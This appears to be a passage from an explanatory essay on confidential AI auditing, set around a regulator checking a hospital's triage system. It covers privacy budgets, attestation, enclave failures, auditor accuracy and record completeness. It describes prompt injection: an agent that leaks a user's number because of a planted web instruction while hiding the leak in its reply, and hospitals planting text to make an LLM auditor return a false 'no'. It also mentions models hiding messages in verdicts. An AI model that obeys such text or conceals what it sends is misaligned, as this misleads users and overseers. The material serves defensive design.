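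The cost of noise is that reports lose findings. Urania covers fewer topics than Clio does. Takahashi and Hiraoka's own system starts with a list of candidate statements, such as "users often discuss medication", and privately tests how many records support each one. On WildChat, about 30 per cent of the candidates had enough support to publish. This is how many the system released:

| Total ε | Candidates released | Released statements that lacked support |
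|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 29.5% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 22.0% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 0.4% |

At ε = 1, the report left out most of what was true, and nearly a third of the statements it included were unsupported. Each unsupported statement had only about a 2 per cent chance of release, but there were many of them, and few supported statements were released. A hospital that wanted both strong privacy and a long list of findings would face the same trade-off.

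### Declaring every disclosure

All these methods try to limit what information gets out. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) propose also recording what does get out. In their system, CORDE, an AI service runs in sealed hardware and must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason before sending out any information derived from a user's data. The user can read the log, and the company can't secretly alter it or delete entries.

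In one demonstration, a user gives an AI agent a confidential reference number and later asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a planted instruction to send the number to another address. The agent follows the instruction, but its reply mentions only the opening hours. CORDE doesn't prevent the leak, but the log shows the user exactly what the agent sent and where.

In 723 test tasks in which an agent used services such as online shopping, CORDE's record-keeping increased the average time per task by 0.44 per cent, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched an entry in the log.

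CORDE would suit the hospital's audit as a way to track the query budget. A complete log of verdicts from every session and every questioner would show how many bits the hospital had revealed, and neither side could dispute the total. But CORDE would not set the limit on that total. Shiina and colleagues make the same point about OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which checks users' conversations and releases only a short, predefined signal from each check. Each signal is small, but nobody has yet settled how much a long series of them should be allowed to reveal. CORDE also ignores timing, and it assumes that companies won't hide messages in their declarations, since the record might later expose them.

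### When better analysis reveals more

Daley raises a broader objection, using the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let monitors check them. The same analysis that detects a forbidden run can also reveal information that nobody agreed to share. A series of routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, satellite images and job advertisements, the reports might show when the laboratory's next model is due. The monitored side also has to consider what future AI could reveal, because a rival can store the reports and analyse them again with better systems in ten years.

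Daley expects this to become a cycle. A state that fears unintended inferences shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its rival then demands more access, and the state becomes more fearful.

The counting bound is only a partial answer. No future AI can get more than 80 bits about the records from 80 bits of answers, but outside information reduces the number of bits needed to identify someone, as knowing the village reduced the search from eighteen questions to ten. An answer that is harmless today might be enough to identify someone when combined with data that another organisation leaks later.

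The two sides can also vet the questions in advance. Anthropic did this in its pilot and first ran each study on public conversations, which would probably have exposed a question designed to extract private details. Daley wants something similar for arms control. Technical experts would test what a monitoring system reveals under repeated questions and in combination with other data, and the inspected side could check what the monitors collected and kept.

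However, a reviewer can't know everything the regulator already knows, so vetting will miss some dangerous questions. Vetting works better on a complete list than on one question at a time, because a reviewer who sees all 40 questions together can notice that two of the groups are identical except that one includes the mayor. If those two questions arrived an hour apart, the reviewer would have to remember the first group to notice this.

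## Can both sides trust the hardware that runs the auditor?

A limit on answers protects the hospital's patients only if the program that enforces it is really running and nobody can look inside the machine. The regulator also depends on the machine, because a hospital that could tamper with it could fake a verdict. Remote attestation is supposed to reassure both sides, but it relies on a series of steps from the chip factory to the published source code, and each step requires trusting someone.

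### From the factory to the source code

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses a private signing key into each of the company's current data-centre graphics chips, and no software can read it. A valid signature on a statement proves that a genuine chip produced it, provided nobody else has the key. The regulator must therefore trust that the manufacturer kept no copy and that nobody has extracted the key since.

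The next link is the measurement, a hash of the loaded program. The hardware signs it together with a random number from the regulator, so the hospital can't replay an old statement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so the regulator is still trusting whoever wrote the program.

Publishing the source code reduces the need for that trust. The developers release the code with exact build instructions, so anyone who follows them gets the same program, byte for byte, and the same measurement. Ordinary build tools often insert dates or file paths that would change the measurement, so the developers have to remove them. If the regulator's measurement matches the one from the machine, that proves the machine is running the published code. The regulator must still trust the people who reviewed the code and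 the tools that built it.

A short program is easier to review. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, a relay that passes messages to AI companies without letting the relay's operator read them, and kept its trusted part to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in the code, one ordinary AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. An auditing program is much larger. Rowstron's takes up 86.3 megabytes even without a language model. If the model runs in the enclave too, the measurement can show which weights the machine loaded, but nobody can read billions of weights to check for hidden behaviour.

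The last safeguard is a public log of releases. The developers can add entries to it but can't remove them. Without the log, they could make a special version for one hospital and withdraw it afterwards. The log doesn't prevent a bad release, but it keeps a permanent record that anyone can check.

The hospital has to check the chain before it sends any files, because it can't get them back if a later check fails. The regulator has to check it before accepting a verdict.

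### Extending the enclave to graphics chips

Early enclaves protected small programs on a computer's main processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP now protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. But large language models run on graphics chips, so a patient's file used to leave the protected area as soon as the model began processing it.

NVIDIA closed this gap with a confidential mode on its Hopper and newer Blackwell chips. The main processor and the graphics chip each produce a signed report, and the graphics chip releases the keys for the encrypted link between them only after the reports pass the check. Blackwell also encrypts traffic among up to eight graphics chips, which matters because the largest models don't fit on one.

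The protection slows processing somewhat. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip, and the loss shrank as the chip handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

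| Job on Blackwell chips | Speed lost to the protection |
|---|---|
| Running a model with 229 billion parameters on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a smaller model on one chip with standard software | 35–39% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |

The slow case comes from the software. Each instruction the main processor sends to the graphics chip takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. One test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, and each step took 2.4 times as long under protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one, a step took only 4 per cent longer.

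*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found that, with protection on, a larger model may reach its limit with fewer simultaneous users. That hardly matters for an audit with one questioner. If the hospital's audit took 100 hours without protection, a 3 per cent loss would add about three hours. A zero-knowledge proof of the same work would take far longer.

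Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, although Chrapek's university-led team also found a fairly small one. None of these speed figures is evidence that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid state that they assume the security guarantee holds and measure only the slowdown it causes.

### A model inside the enclave or a stronger one outside

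Agentic Witnessing offers two ways to run the auditing model. In the local version, a small open model such as Llama-8B runs inside the enclave, and the files never leave it. In the remote version, the program in the enclave sends what it reads to a stronger model run by a company such as Google or OpenAI, which can then see the hospital's data. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and lets the data holder use its own account with the company, so that any confidentiality agreement the two already have applies.

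A hospital might accept this if the company already handles its patient data under contract. But the remote version also gives the regulator less assurance, because the attestation covers the program in the enclave and the judgement comes from a machine outside it. The regulator can verify that the program sent the question to the company's address, but must trust the company about which model answered. A sealed relay like AEGIS doesn't solve this, because it protects messages on the way to the AI company and assumes that the company is honest.

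Rowstron's tests emulated the enclave, so they didn't check the hardware guarantee. They also used only the remote version, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they don't show whether a small local model would do as well.

### What companies offer now

The choice is less stark than when Rowstron wrote, because much larger models now run under attestation. The Blackwell tests used an open model with 229 billion parameters, almost 30 times the size of Llama-8B. Both sides can also test an open model's exact weights before the audit.

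Some companies offer their own models this way. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses that want a dedicated copy of its models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the service is meant to keep both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading a customer's data. When each machine starts, Intel checks its measurements against approved values. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models. Until it does, customers can confirm that the approved software is running but can't read all of it.

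A Cohere executive told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't establish whether the machine is checked for each request or only when it starts. NVIDIA says the check typically happens once, at startup. For a long audit, the regulator should ask for repeated checks, since passing at startup doesn't show that the machine can still be trusted two days later.

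Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for its Claude models. Most of the software that runs Claude would stay outside the trusted area, where engineers could change it freely. A small program called the loader would decrypt the data, pass it to the AI chip and encrypt the result. A separate key server would give the loader keys only after checking the loader's measurement. Anthropic is also exploring whether outside parties could check the code and run their own key servers. In an audit, the hospital could then use its own key server to hold the key to its files and release it only to the agreed program.

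Anthropic presented this as early research and said that not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. In the meantime, it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the software that separates virtual machines. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026. A regulator that wants an attested auditor can therefore use a large open model or one of Cohere's, but may have to wait for the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

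The AI company could also bring its secret model to the hospital. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which an AI company sends its encrypted model to a customer's own machines, and a key server releases the decryption key only after those machines pass attestation. The hospital could then use the model without sending files to the AI company, and it couldn't copy the weights. But the secrecy of the weights would depend on a chip in the hospital's server room.

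### How enclaves have failed

Researchers have broken enclave protections repeatedly since at least 2018. Some attacks needed only software on the same machine, and others inferred secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Manufacturers have usually released updates to counter the software attacks. Because an attestation statement can include the version of the chip's internal software, a regulator can reject machines that lack the latest fixes.

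Attacks by someone with physical access to the machine are harder to fix. In 2025, several academic teams used such access to defeat protections on current Intel and AMD server processors, and one recovered keys that the processors use for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design the products to resist such attacks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper chips is likewise not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

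In commercial services, the recent failures have come from software and settings. Miller describes two cases from late 2026. At Phala, a company that runs models only in enclaves, intruders breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the protected machine by exploiting a flaw in the open-source model-serving software. Attestation couldn't have prevented the NEAR AI attack, because the flawed software had been approved.

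Publishing the code wasn't enough in that case either. Volunteers had been reviewing NEAR AI's releases since July and flagged part of the problem in August, but they missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller, whose own review of another service missed a serious flaw, knows of only one professional audit of the software these services share, and he found no service whose bug bounty covers it. A regulator that wants to rely on published code should probably pay for a review of it.

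The Phala breach came to light because the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. A hospital could copy this simple test by adding a few invented patients with working email addresses to a trial run. A message to one of those addresses would reveal a leak, but data could still leak without anyone writing to them.

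### Who has the machine?

Physical attacks matter more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing because the data holder often has the machine. If the auditor runs in a hospital's own server room, the hospital already owns the files, so the risk is that it extracts the attestation key and signs a verdict from an audit that never took place. If the regulator accepts a signature from any genuine chip of the right type, a key stolen from any one of those chips would be enough to forge a verdict.

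Moving the machine changes who has to worry.

| Where the machine stands | Who could tamper with it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital's staff | The regulator receives a forged verdict |
| The regulator's office | The regulator's staff | The regulator reads the patients' files |
| A commercial cloud | The cloud provider's staff | Either, if someone bribes or compels them |

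The cloud is probably the best place to run the auditor for most audits. A large provider has little interest in one hospital's triage system and would lose many customers if its staff broke into machines. In Agentic Witnessing the data holder starts the auditor, but Rowstron suggests running it on a cloud service such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. The regulator would still need to know that the chip is in the provider's building, because an attestation that identifies only the chip and its program would look the same if the chip were in the hospital. The provider could solve this by giving the regulator a list of the chips in its building, so the regulator could reject signatures from any others.

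A cloud provider isn't neutral if it is under investigation or built the AI system in question. The two sides could then guard the machine themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest enclosing it in a case that shows signs of any tampering, monitoring it with cameras and other sensors, and having the hardware send signed replies every few seconds. If the replies stopped, an inspector could visit. However, AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is weak evidence of cheating.

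### Companies and rival states

The hardware in a commercial audit doesn't need to be unbreakable, as long as cheating isn't worth the effort and risk. To forge a verdict, a hospital would need specialists willing to commit a crime, any of whom might later confess, all to avoid a penalty it could probably survive. The same applies to a company that shows its source code to an investor. Both sides can also go to court, and neither has much reason to think that Intel or NVIDIA is working for the other.

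Rival states don't have these reassurances. A government can spend years and large sums on breaking a single chip, and no court will punish it. The United States and China would also have to agree on whose chips to trust. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so Chinese inspectors would have to believe that these companies had not secretly kept keys or built in a backdoor. Harack and colleagues know of no way to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so inspectors couldn't settle the question by examining the chip. Harack and colleagues also warn that a state skilled in cyber operations might find flaws that let it steal data or corrupt the results. They say no civilian AI data centre is believed to be secure against a determined attack by such a state.

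Harack and colleagues nevertheless think that states could verify rules about AI computations within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their goal is "verifiable confidential computing", in which a state keeps its computations secret but can later prove exactly what it ran. The plan involves two data centres, one belonging to the inspected state and a neutral one that both sides build and guard together. It works like this:

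1. While the state trains or uses its AI models, equipment in its data centre publishes commitments to the code, the inputs and the results.
2. The state later sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral centre.
3. Software at the neutral centre checks that the data matches the commitments.
4. The other state's tests, which may include an AI system that reads text, run on the data. Both states learn the results, and the centre then deletes the data.

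The report describes two approaches to step 1. In the first, the AI chips make the commitments with their own confidential computing features. Some leading chips already have these features, so states could start soon, but this approach has every weakness the chips have. In the second, separate network equipment records the traffic and makes the commitments, so the AI chips need no special features. This equipment can be much simpler than an AI chip, and the two states could make it together in an older type of factory. Chips exchange too much data for it to record everything, so it would sit at the edge of each group of dozens or hundreds of chips. Harack and colleagues say the equipment's cost, difficulty and timetable are still uncertain.

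The second approach still requires trust in confidential computing, because the neutral centre uses it in both approaches. But the two states can inspect the neutral centre's machines before installation and watch them afterwards, which makes a physical attack much harder to hide. States could also use both approaches at once in the inspected data centre, so that a cheat would have to defeat two independent systems. Neither approach on its own can verify a computation that uses outside tools such as the internet, since data could enter or leave through them.

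Harack and colleagues suggest that a regulator within one country could build a neutral centre too. Industry and civil society groups would inspect it, so that the regulator could show it had no way to read the data. For the hospital, this might mean a small room of machines that the regulator, a hospital association and a patients' group had checked and sealed together. That would be excessive for one audit, but it could make sense if every hospital in the country used the same room.

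## How reliable is the auditor's answer?

Even on sound hardware, the auditing model may misread the files. The fullest test so far is Rowstron's trial of Agentic Witnessing on 21 published computer science papers. The code behind them was public, but he treated it as private, so the questioner's model could access the paper and only the auditing model could access the code. Audits using Gemini 3 Pro Preview took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for replies.

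### Twenty-one audits, run twice

Rowstron asked the same five questions about each codebase twice, once with its matching paper and once with a paper picked at random from the other twenty.

| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper | Codebases whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
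| Is the code complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is all the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

When the model was given the right paper, Rowstron expected it to answer yes to both of the first two questions every time. It gave five other answers, which seemed correct when he looked into them. The code for ALPS, a scheduling system, lacked the Linux kernel changes it needs to run. The FwdLLM paper describes training on Android phones, but its repository held only a simulation. StreamBox accounted for two of the five answers, because its repository contained the system's name but none of its main parts. The fifth answer concerned Sarathi-Serve, whose code lacked the scripts for the paper's experiments. The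 paper directs readers to a separate branch of the code for those scripts, so the answer was right about the files the model saw but possibly wrong about the research.

With the wrong paper, all 42 answers to the first two questions were no. This is reassuring, but the test was easy, since a random swap might pair a paper on video streaming with code for a scheduler. A harder case arose by accident when an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed them. The audit found that the limits were missing. A regulator would care about this kind of mismatch, but it is a single example.

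The last three questions don't depend on the paper, and the code was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed, or 29 per cent. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20 per cent, probably because he divided by all 105 answers, which gives 17 per cent but includes the 42 that were supposed to change.

If each question has one right answer, at least 18 of the 126 answers in the two runs (14 per cent) were wrong, because contradictory answers cannot both be right. The true share could be higher, since both runs can make the same mistake. Rowstron attributes the changed answers to borderline cases. This is plausible for "production quality", which has no agreed definition, but less convincing for the cryptography, where five answers switched between yes and no.

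### What nobody checked by hand

Rowstron believes the results are mostly correct but says he did not manually check every statement about every repository. As a control, he gave Gemini CLI, a coding agent, full access to the code, the paper and the verdicts, and told it to answer the questions itself before comparing its answers with the verdicts. It agreed with every answer to the first two questions and disputed 11 of the other 63 answers. In three of those 11, it gave the same one-word answer and disputed only the reasons.

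Some of the disputes look like false alarms by the auditor. For example, it reported insecure home-made cryptography in the bpftime project, where Gemini CLI found only correct use of a standard library. For StreamBox, the auditor first found that the code didn't implement the system, then two questions later found that the code was complete. The auditor retains nothing between questions, which helps privacy but lets it contradict itself.

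The control is weaker than it sounds because Gemini CLI ran on the same Gemini model as the auditor, so the two could make the same mistakes. Gemini CLI also had access to the auditor's verdicts while it worked, and a person had to give it hints when it tried to read more text than the model could hold. The 18 yeses to the first question matter most here because any missed mismatch would be among them. Rowstron inspected the surprising answers, which did not include the yeses.

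### How often models miss a mismatch

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured this kind of miss. They collected 92 real cases in which published code departs from its paper, drawn from GitHub complaints and reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce the work. They gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 per cent of the known cases.

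Most of the discrepancies that the models did report were real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 extra discrepancies that three of the models had claimed in 20 papers, and judged 94 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to be real, 86 per cent of GPT-5's and 67 per cent of those from a small open model. They consider missed discrepancies a more serious fault in a verifier than false reports, since a person can reject a false report but nobody sees a discrepancy that the model overlooked.

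Three of their findings bear on the hospital.

- Models did worst when the code contained something that the paper left out. A regulator worries about just this case, a triage system that does something its documentation doesn't mention.
- Performance fell as the paper and code got longer. The typical pair ran to about 57,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), far less than a hospital's records.
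- Most models did worst on the newest papers, probably because they had met the older ones in training. All of Rowstron's 21 codebases were public too, so his results may flatter an auditor that will have to read files no model has seen.

Rowstron's auditor has an advantage over the models in this test because it can search the files repeatedly to answer pointed questions. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divided the search for discrepancies among several agents and improved both recall (the share of real discrepancies found) and precision (the share of reports that are true) by up to 22.8 per cent. The system needed filters because the agents reported too much. Models newer than those in the test may also do better, but nobody has published a comparable figure for a private audit.

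In other tasks, models err by being too harsh. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) had a model judge whether code correctly reproduced a method from a paper. When the model disagreed with human graders, it had nearly always rejected code that they accepted. It was comparing each program with a reference solution and marked down correct programs that looked different. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model auditor is generally lenient or generally harsh, and would have to measure the auditor's errors on the question the regulator intends to ask.

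### The wording of the question

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard of comparison either. Many computer science conferences award badges to papers whose code is available, works and can be reused. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers separately reviewed 24 sets of code and chose the same badge only 54.2 per cent of the time. The rules were unclear, for instance, about whether "functional" code must reproduce every result or only a representative one. After settling such points, the two reviewed the same 24 sets again and agreed on all of them.

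Replacing the official badge policy with a detailed scoring guide also helped models. On 60 further cases, it raised three coding agents' agreement with the human decision by 11 to 28 percentage points. The best system, an agent that Wu and colleagues built around the guide, agreed 70.56 per cent of the time. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on security papers. In just over 72 per cent of cases, its tools correctly judged whether a paper's results were reproducible. The paper presents the tools as help for reviewers rather than a substitute.

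Models do better when they have to trace every claim to a piece of evidence. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a model audits attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. It has to trace each reported number to the program run that produced it, and ordinary code turns its findings into a score. Over 396 attempts, its verdicts matched those of human graders with an F1 of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) used models to label claims about software and found the models most useful where the evidence was in a file and least useful where someone had to judge intent.

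For the hospital, this is a reason to ask "does the code give a weight to antiretroviral drugs?" rather than "does the system discriminate?". The regulator must then draw the final conclusion itself from a set of answers to narrow questions, and some of those answers will be wrong.

### What a "yes" is worth when violations are rare

Even an accurate auditor raises mostly false alarms if few of the audited parties have done anything wrong. Suppose a regulator audits 10,000 hospitals, 1 per cent of which have broken the rule. The model flags 95 per cent of the guilty hospitals (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the innocent ones (its specificity).

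| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hospitals that broke the rule | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 hospitals that did not | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 590 hospitals for which the auditor answered yes, only 95 (16 per cent) had broken the rule, so a regulator that fined all 590 would wrongly fine 495 of them.

A no looks very reliable by comparison, since only 5 of 9,410 are wrong. But this holds only if the model catches nearly every violation. If it caught only 46.7 per cent, as the best models did in SciCoQA, 53 guilty hospitals would pass. A hospital with a no would then have a 0.56 per cent chance of being guilty, compared with 1 per cent before the audit, so the regulator would have learned very little.

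Auditing on suspicion helps more than modestly improving the model does. If the regulator audits only hospitals that patients have complained about, and 30 per cent of those have broken the rule, a yes from the original model is right 89 per cent of the time.

False alarms are a much bigger problem if the model has to judge every patient's file and a single hit makes the verdict yes, as in the plan that edits each file and runs the triage system twice. With 200,000 files, a false alarm in one file out of 10,000 would produce about 20 false hits and make a wrong yes almost certain. An innocent hospital would have a 95 per cent chance of a no only if the model made no more than one such error in about 3.9 million files. Testing can't establish an error rate that low. A perfect score on 1,000 invented patient files would show only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence,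 which still allows up to 600 false hits. So the regulator should ask whether the number of hits exceeds what the model's known error rate would produce, or have a person under a duty of confidence look at the few files the model flags.

A second check also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If another test with the same 95 per cent accuracy also flags a hospital, the chance that the hospital is guilty rises from 16 to 78 per cent. Asking the same model again would help much less, because whatever confused it the first time is still in the file.

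### Instructions planted in the records

The errors described so far are unintentional, but the hospital could also mislead the model deliberately. It prepares the files that the model reads, so it could include text meant for the model, such as a code comment telling it to ignore problems. This is called prompt injection. The filter on answers doesn't prevent it, because the filter stops the model from revealing a patient's diagnosis but lets a false "no" through like any other. Rowstron concludes that the auditor can't avoid reading such text without also missing things it needs to read, and his defences are mostly meant to make the attempt risky.

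First, the hospital commits to its files before the audit begins, so it has to plant any text in advance and can't adapt it to what the model is looking for. Every file the model opens also goes into a record that both sides sign. Rowstron used formal verification software to check that a hospital can't obtain a verdict while keeping the planted text out of that record. He calls this a sword of Damocles, because a hospital that cheats successfully has signed evidence of its own cheating. This deters a hospital only if it expects someone to read the record eventually.

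The regulator can also ask whether the files contain instructions aimed at an auditor. A hospital might try to keep a file with such instructions out of search results, but the instructions have no effect unless the model opens the file. When it does, the auditor can notice that an earlier search should have returned the file, and stop the audit. Rowstron thinks a cheat would probably be caught. However, the same model answers the question about planted instructions, and text that misled it once might mislead it again. His paper reports no experiment in which a data holder tried to plant instructions, so there is no measured rate of how often they would work or be caught.

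An audit can limit the damage from planted text by having the model read each patient's notes separately and using code to combine the results. Text planted in one file then affects only that patient's result. To protect itself completely, a hospital would have to plant text in every file that might incriminate it, which is much easier to spot than a single comment.

### A model that both sides can inspect

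The hospital's chances of misleading the auditor depend heavily on whether it can practise. If the auditor is an open model, with weights that anyone can download, the hospital can run an identical copy on its own machines and try different wordings until one works reliably, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that open models let an adversary construct misleading inputs offline, even though such models seem the natural choice for an auditor that both sides must trust. But they also point out that full attestation in an enclave practically requires open weights and open software.

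With a closed model, the hospital would have to practise through the company's public service, where the company might notice, or enter the audit unpractised. But a closed model also requires both sides to trust what the company says about how it trained the model. Someone could have trained it to favour certain hospitals or to hide messages in its verdicts. Someone could have done the same to an open model, but anyone can test an open model as much as they like without its maker knowing.

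A closed model that the regulator has chosen and tested might satisfy both sides, because they need to trust it for different things. The regulator relies on the verdict, so it must trust the model's judgement. The hospital mainly needs to know that the model can't reveal much and that a wrong verdict can be contested. The limit on answers guarantees the first of these, whoever made the model. A closed model supplied by the hospital would not work, because the regulator would have little reason to believe its verdict.

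If the sides prefer open models, they can make it harder for the hospital to rehearse with planted text by choosing the model late. They could agree on a list of ten, have the hospital commit to its files, and then pick one model with the kind of coin toss AudiFair uses. Planted text would have to work on most of the ten to be worth the risk. Choosing the question late also makes rehearsing harder. Under a signed plan, the hospital can rehearse against the exact prompt, whereas in Agentic Witnessing it has to guess what the regulator will ask.

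### Five models and a vote

Another way to avoid relying on one company is a panel. Five developers in five countries could each supply a model, and a simple program would release only the answer that at least three of them gave. To pass a hidden message through the verdict, three developers would have to collude. The panel might also be more accurate. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong together is

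10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. Among the 10,000 hospitals, a yes would then be right 90 per cent of the time instead of 16.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model was right more often than the majority. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

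Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. His nine had a correlation of 0.39 and so counted as about 2.2 models. Groups of five averaged 1.96. Cleverer ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

Kohli's panel included several older models, but newer ones seem no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as about 1.4 independent models. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, because the leading ones shared about as many errors as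 three versions of Google's Gemini did.

Suppose that 3 per cent of hospitals have files that mislead every model on the panel, and that each model also makes independent errors that bring its total error rate to 5 per cent. The correlation between any two models' errors is then about 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. The majority answer would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and only 25 per cent of the hospitals it flagged would be flagged correctly. That is better than the 16 per cent for a single model but far below 90 per cent.

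Strong and weak models fail on different cases, so mixing them gives more independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the eleven counted as 3.8 independent models, up from 1.9 for the six alone. The added independence didn't always improve accuracy. In the 400 cases, the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On a second set of 300 cases about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3 per cent against their 68.0.

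Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the panel on a small set of examples with known answers, to find out which mistakes the models share, before choosing how to count the votes. The hospital and the regulator could do this with invented patient files. If two models both miss Biktarvy, the two sides could replace one of them or add a drug list in ordinary code, whose errors don't depend on how a language model was trained. But invented files without planted text wouldn't show how the panel responds to it. If all five models are open, the hospital can test planted text on all of them beforehand, and it needs to mislead only three.

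## How does anyone know that the auditor saw the real and complete records?

A hospital can hide incriminating records from the auditing model by deleting them before the audit. Even a perfect model will then find nothing wrong with the files that remain. A regulator who relies on the verdict therefore relies on three separate claims about those files.

- They are unchanged. The hospital did not alter them once the audit had begun.
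- They are authentic. The hospital made and used these records at the time, and did not rewrite them for the auditor.
- They are complete. The hospital left out nothing that bears on the question.

A commitment proves only that the records haven't changed since it was published. Suppose the triage log has one entry for each of the 200,000 patients, and 20 entries show a patient who lost priority because of HIV. On Sunday the hospital deletes those 20 entries. On Monday it publishes a hash of the remaining 199,980, and on Tuesday the audit starts. The hash matches because the log hasn't changed since Monday. It would also match if the hospital had rewritten the 20 entries on Sunday instead of deleting them. ZkAudit's commitments have the same limit.

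### What the corpus hash fixes

Agentic Witnessing applies a commitment to a whole collection of files. Rowstron's procedure works like this:

1. The hospital's program computes a hash of every file and writes a list that pairs each file name with its hash. If the names themselves are sensitive, the program can disguise them.
2. The program then hashes the list. The result is the corpus hash, a single value that depends on every file. The hospital signs the list and the corpus hash and sends both to the auditor.
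3. Whenever the model opens a file, the auditor computes that file's hash for itself. If the result differs from the hash on the list, the auditor aborts the audit.
4. Both sides keep a running hash of their exchange. It starts from the corpus hash and the session's ticket, and every request and reply updates it:

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, request *i*, reply *i*).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so neither side can later swap one reply for another without changing every value that follows.

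This procedure prevents a hospital from misleading the auditor by changing its records in response to the audit. Suppose the hospital sees the model open the table of risk weights, which includes a weight for antiretroviral drugs, and then rewrites the staff guidelines to give that weight an innocent explanation. The rewritten guidelines don't match the list, so the audit ends with an error as soon as the model opens them.

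The procedure doesn't catch the hospital's deletion of 20 entries on Sunday, because the hospital's own program writes the list from the remaining files. Records can also be left out innocently. In Rowstron's trial, the copy lacked the Sarathi-Serve scripts because they were on a separate branch of the code. Hashes could not have revealed that omission, because the copy was incomplete but unaltered.

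Missing source code is often easy to notice, because a program that calls a missing file won't run. If a hospital deletes entries from a log and renumbers the rest, the log shows no gap, so the regulator would need a record that someone else keeps to detect the deletion. For example, if insurers paid for 200,000 visits and the log lists 199,980, 20 entries are missing. This comparison would miss 20 rewritten entries, though, unless the insurers had also recorded how urgently the hospital treated each patient.

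### What happens outside the audited system

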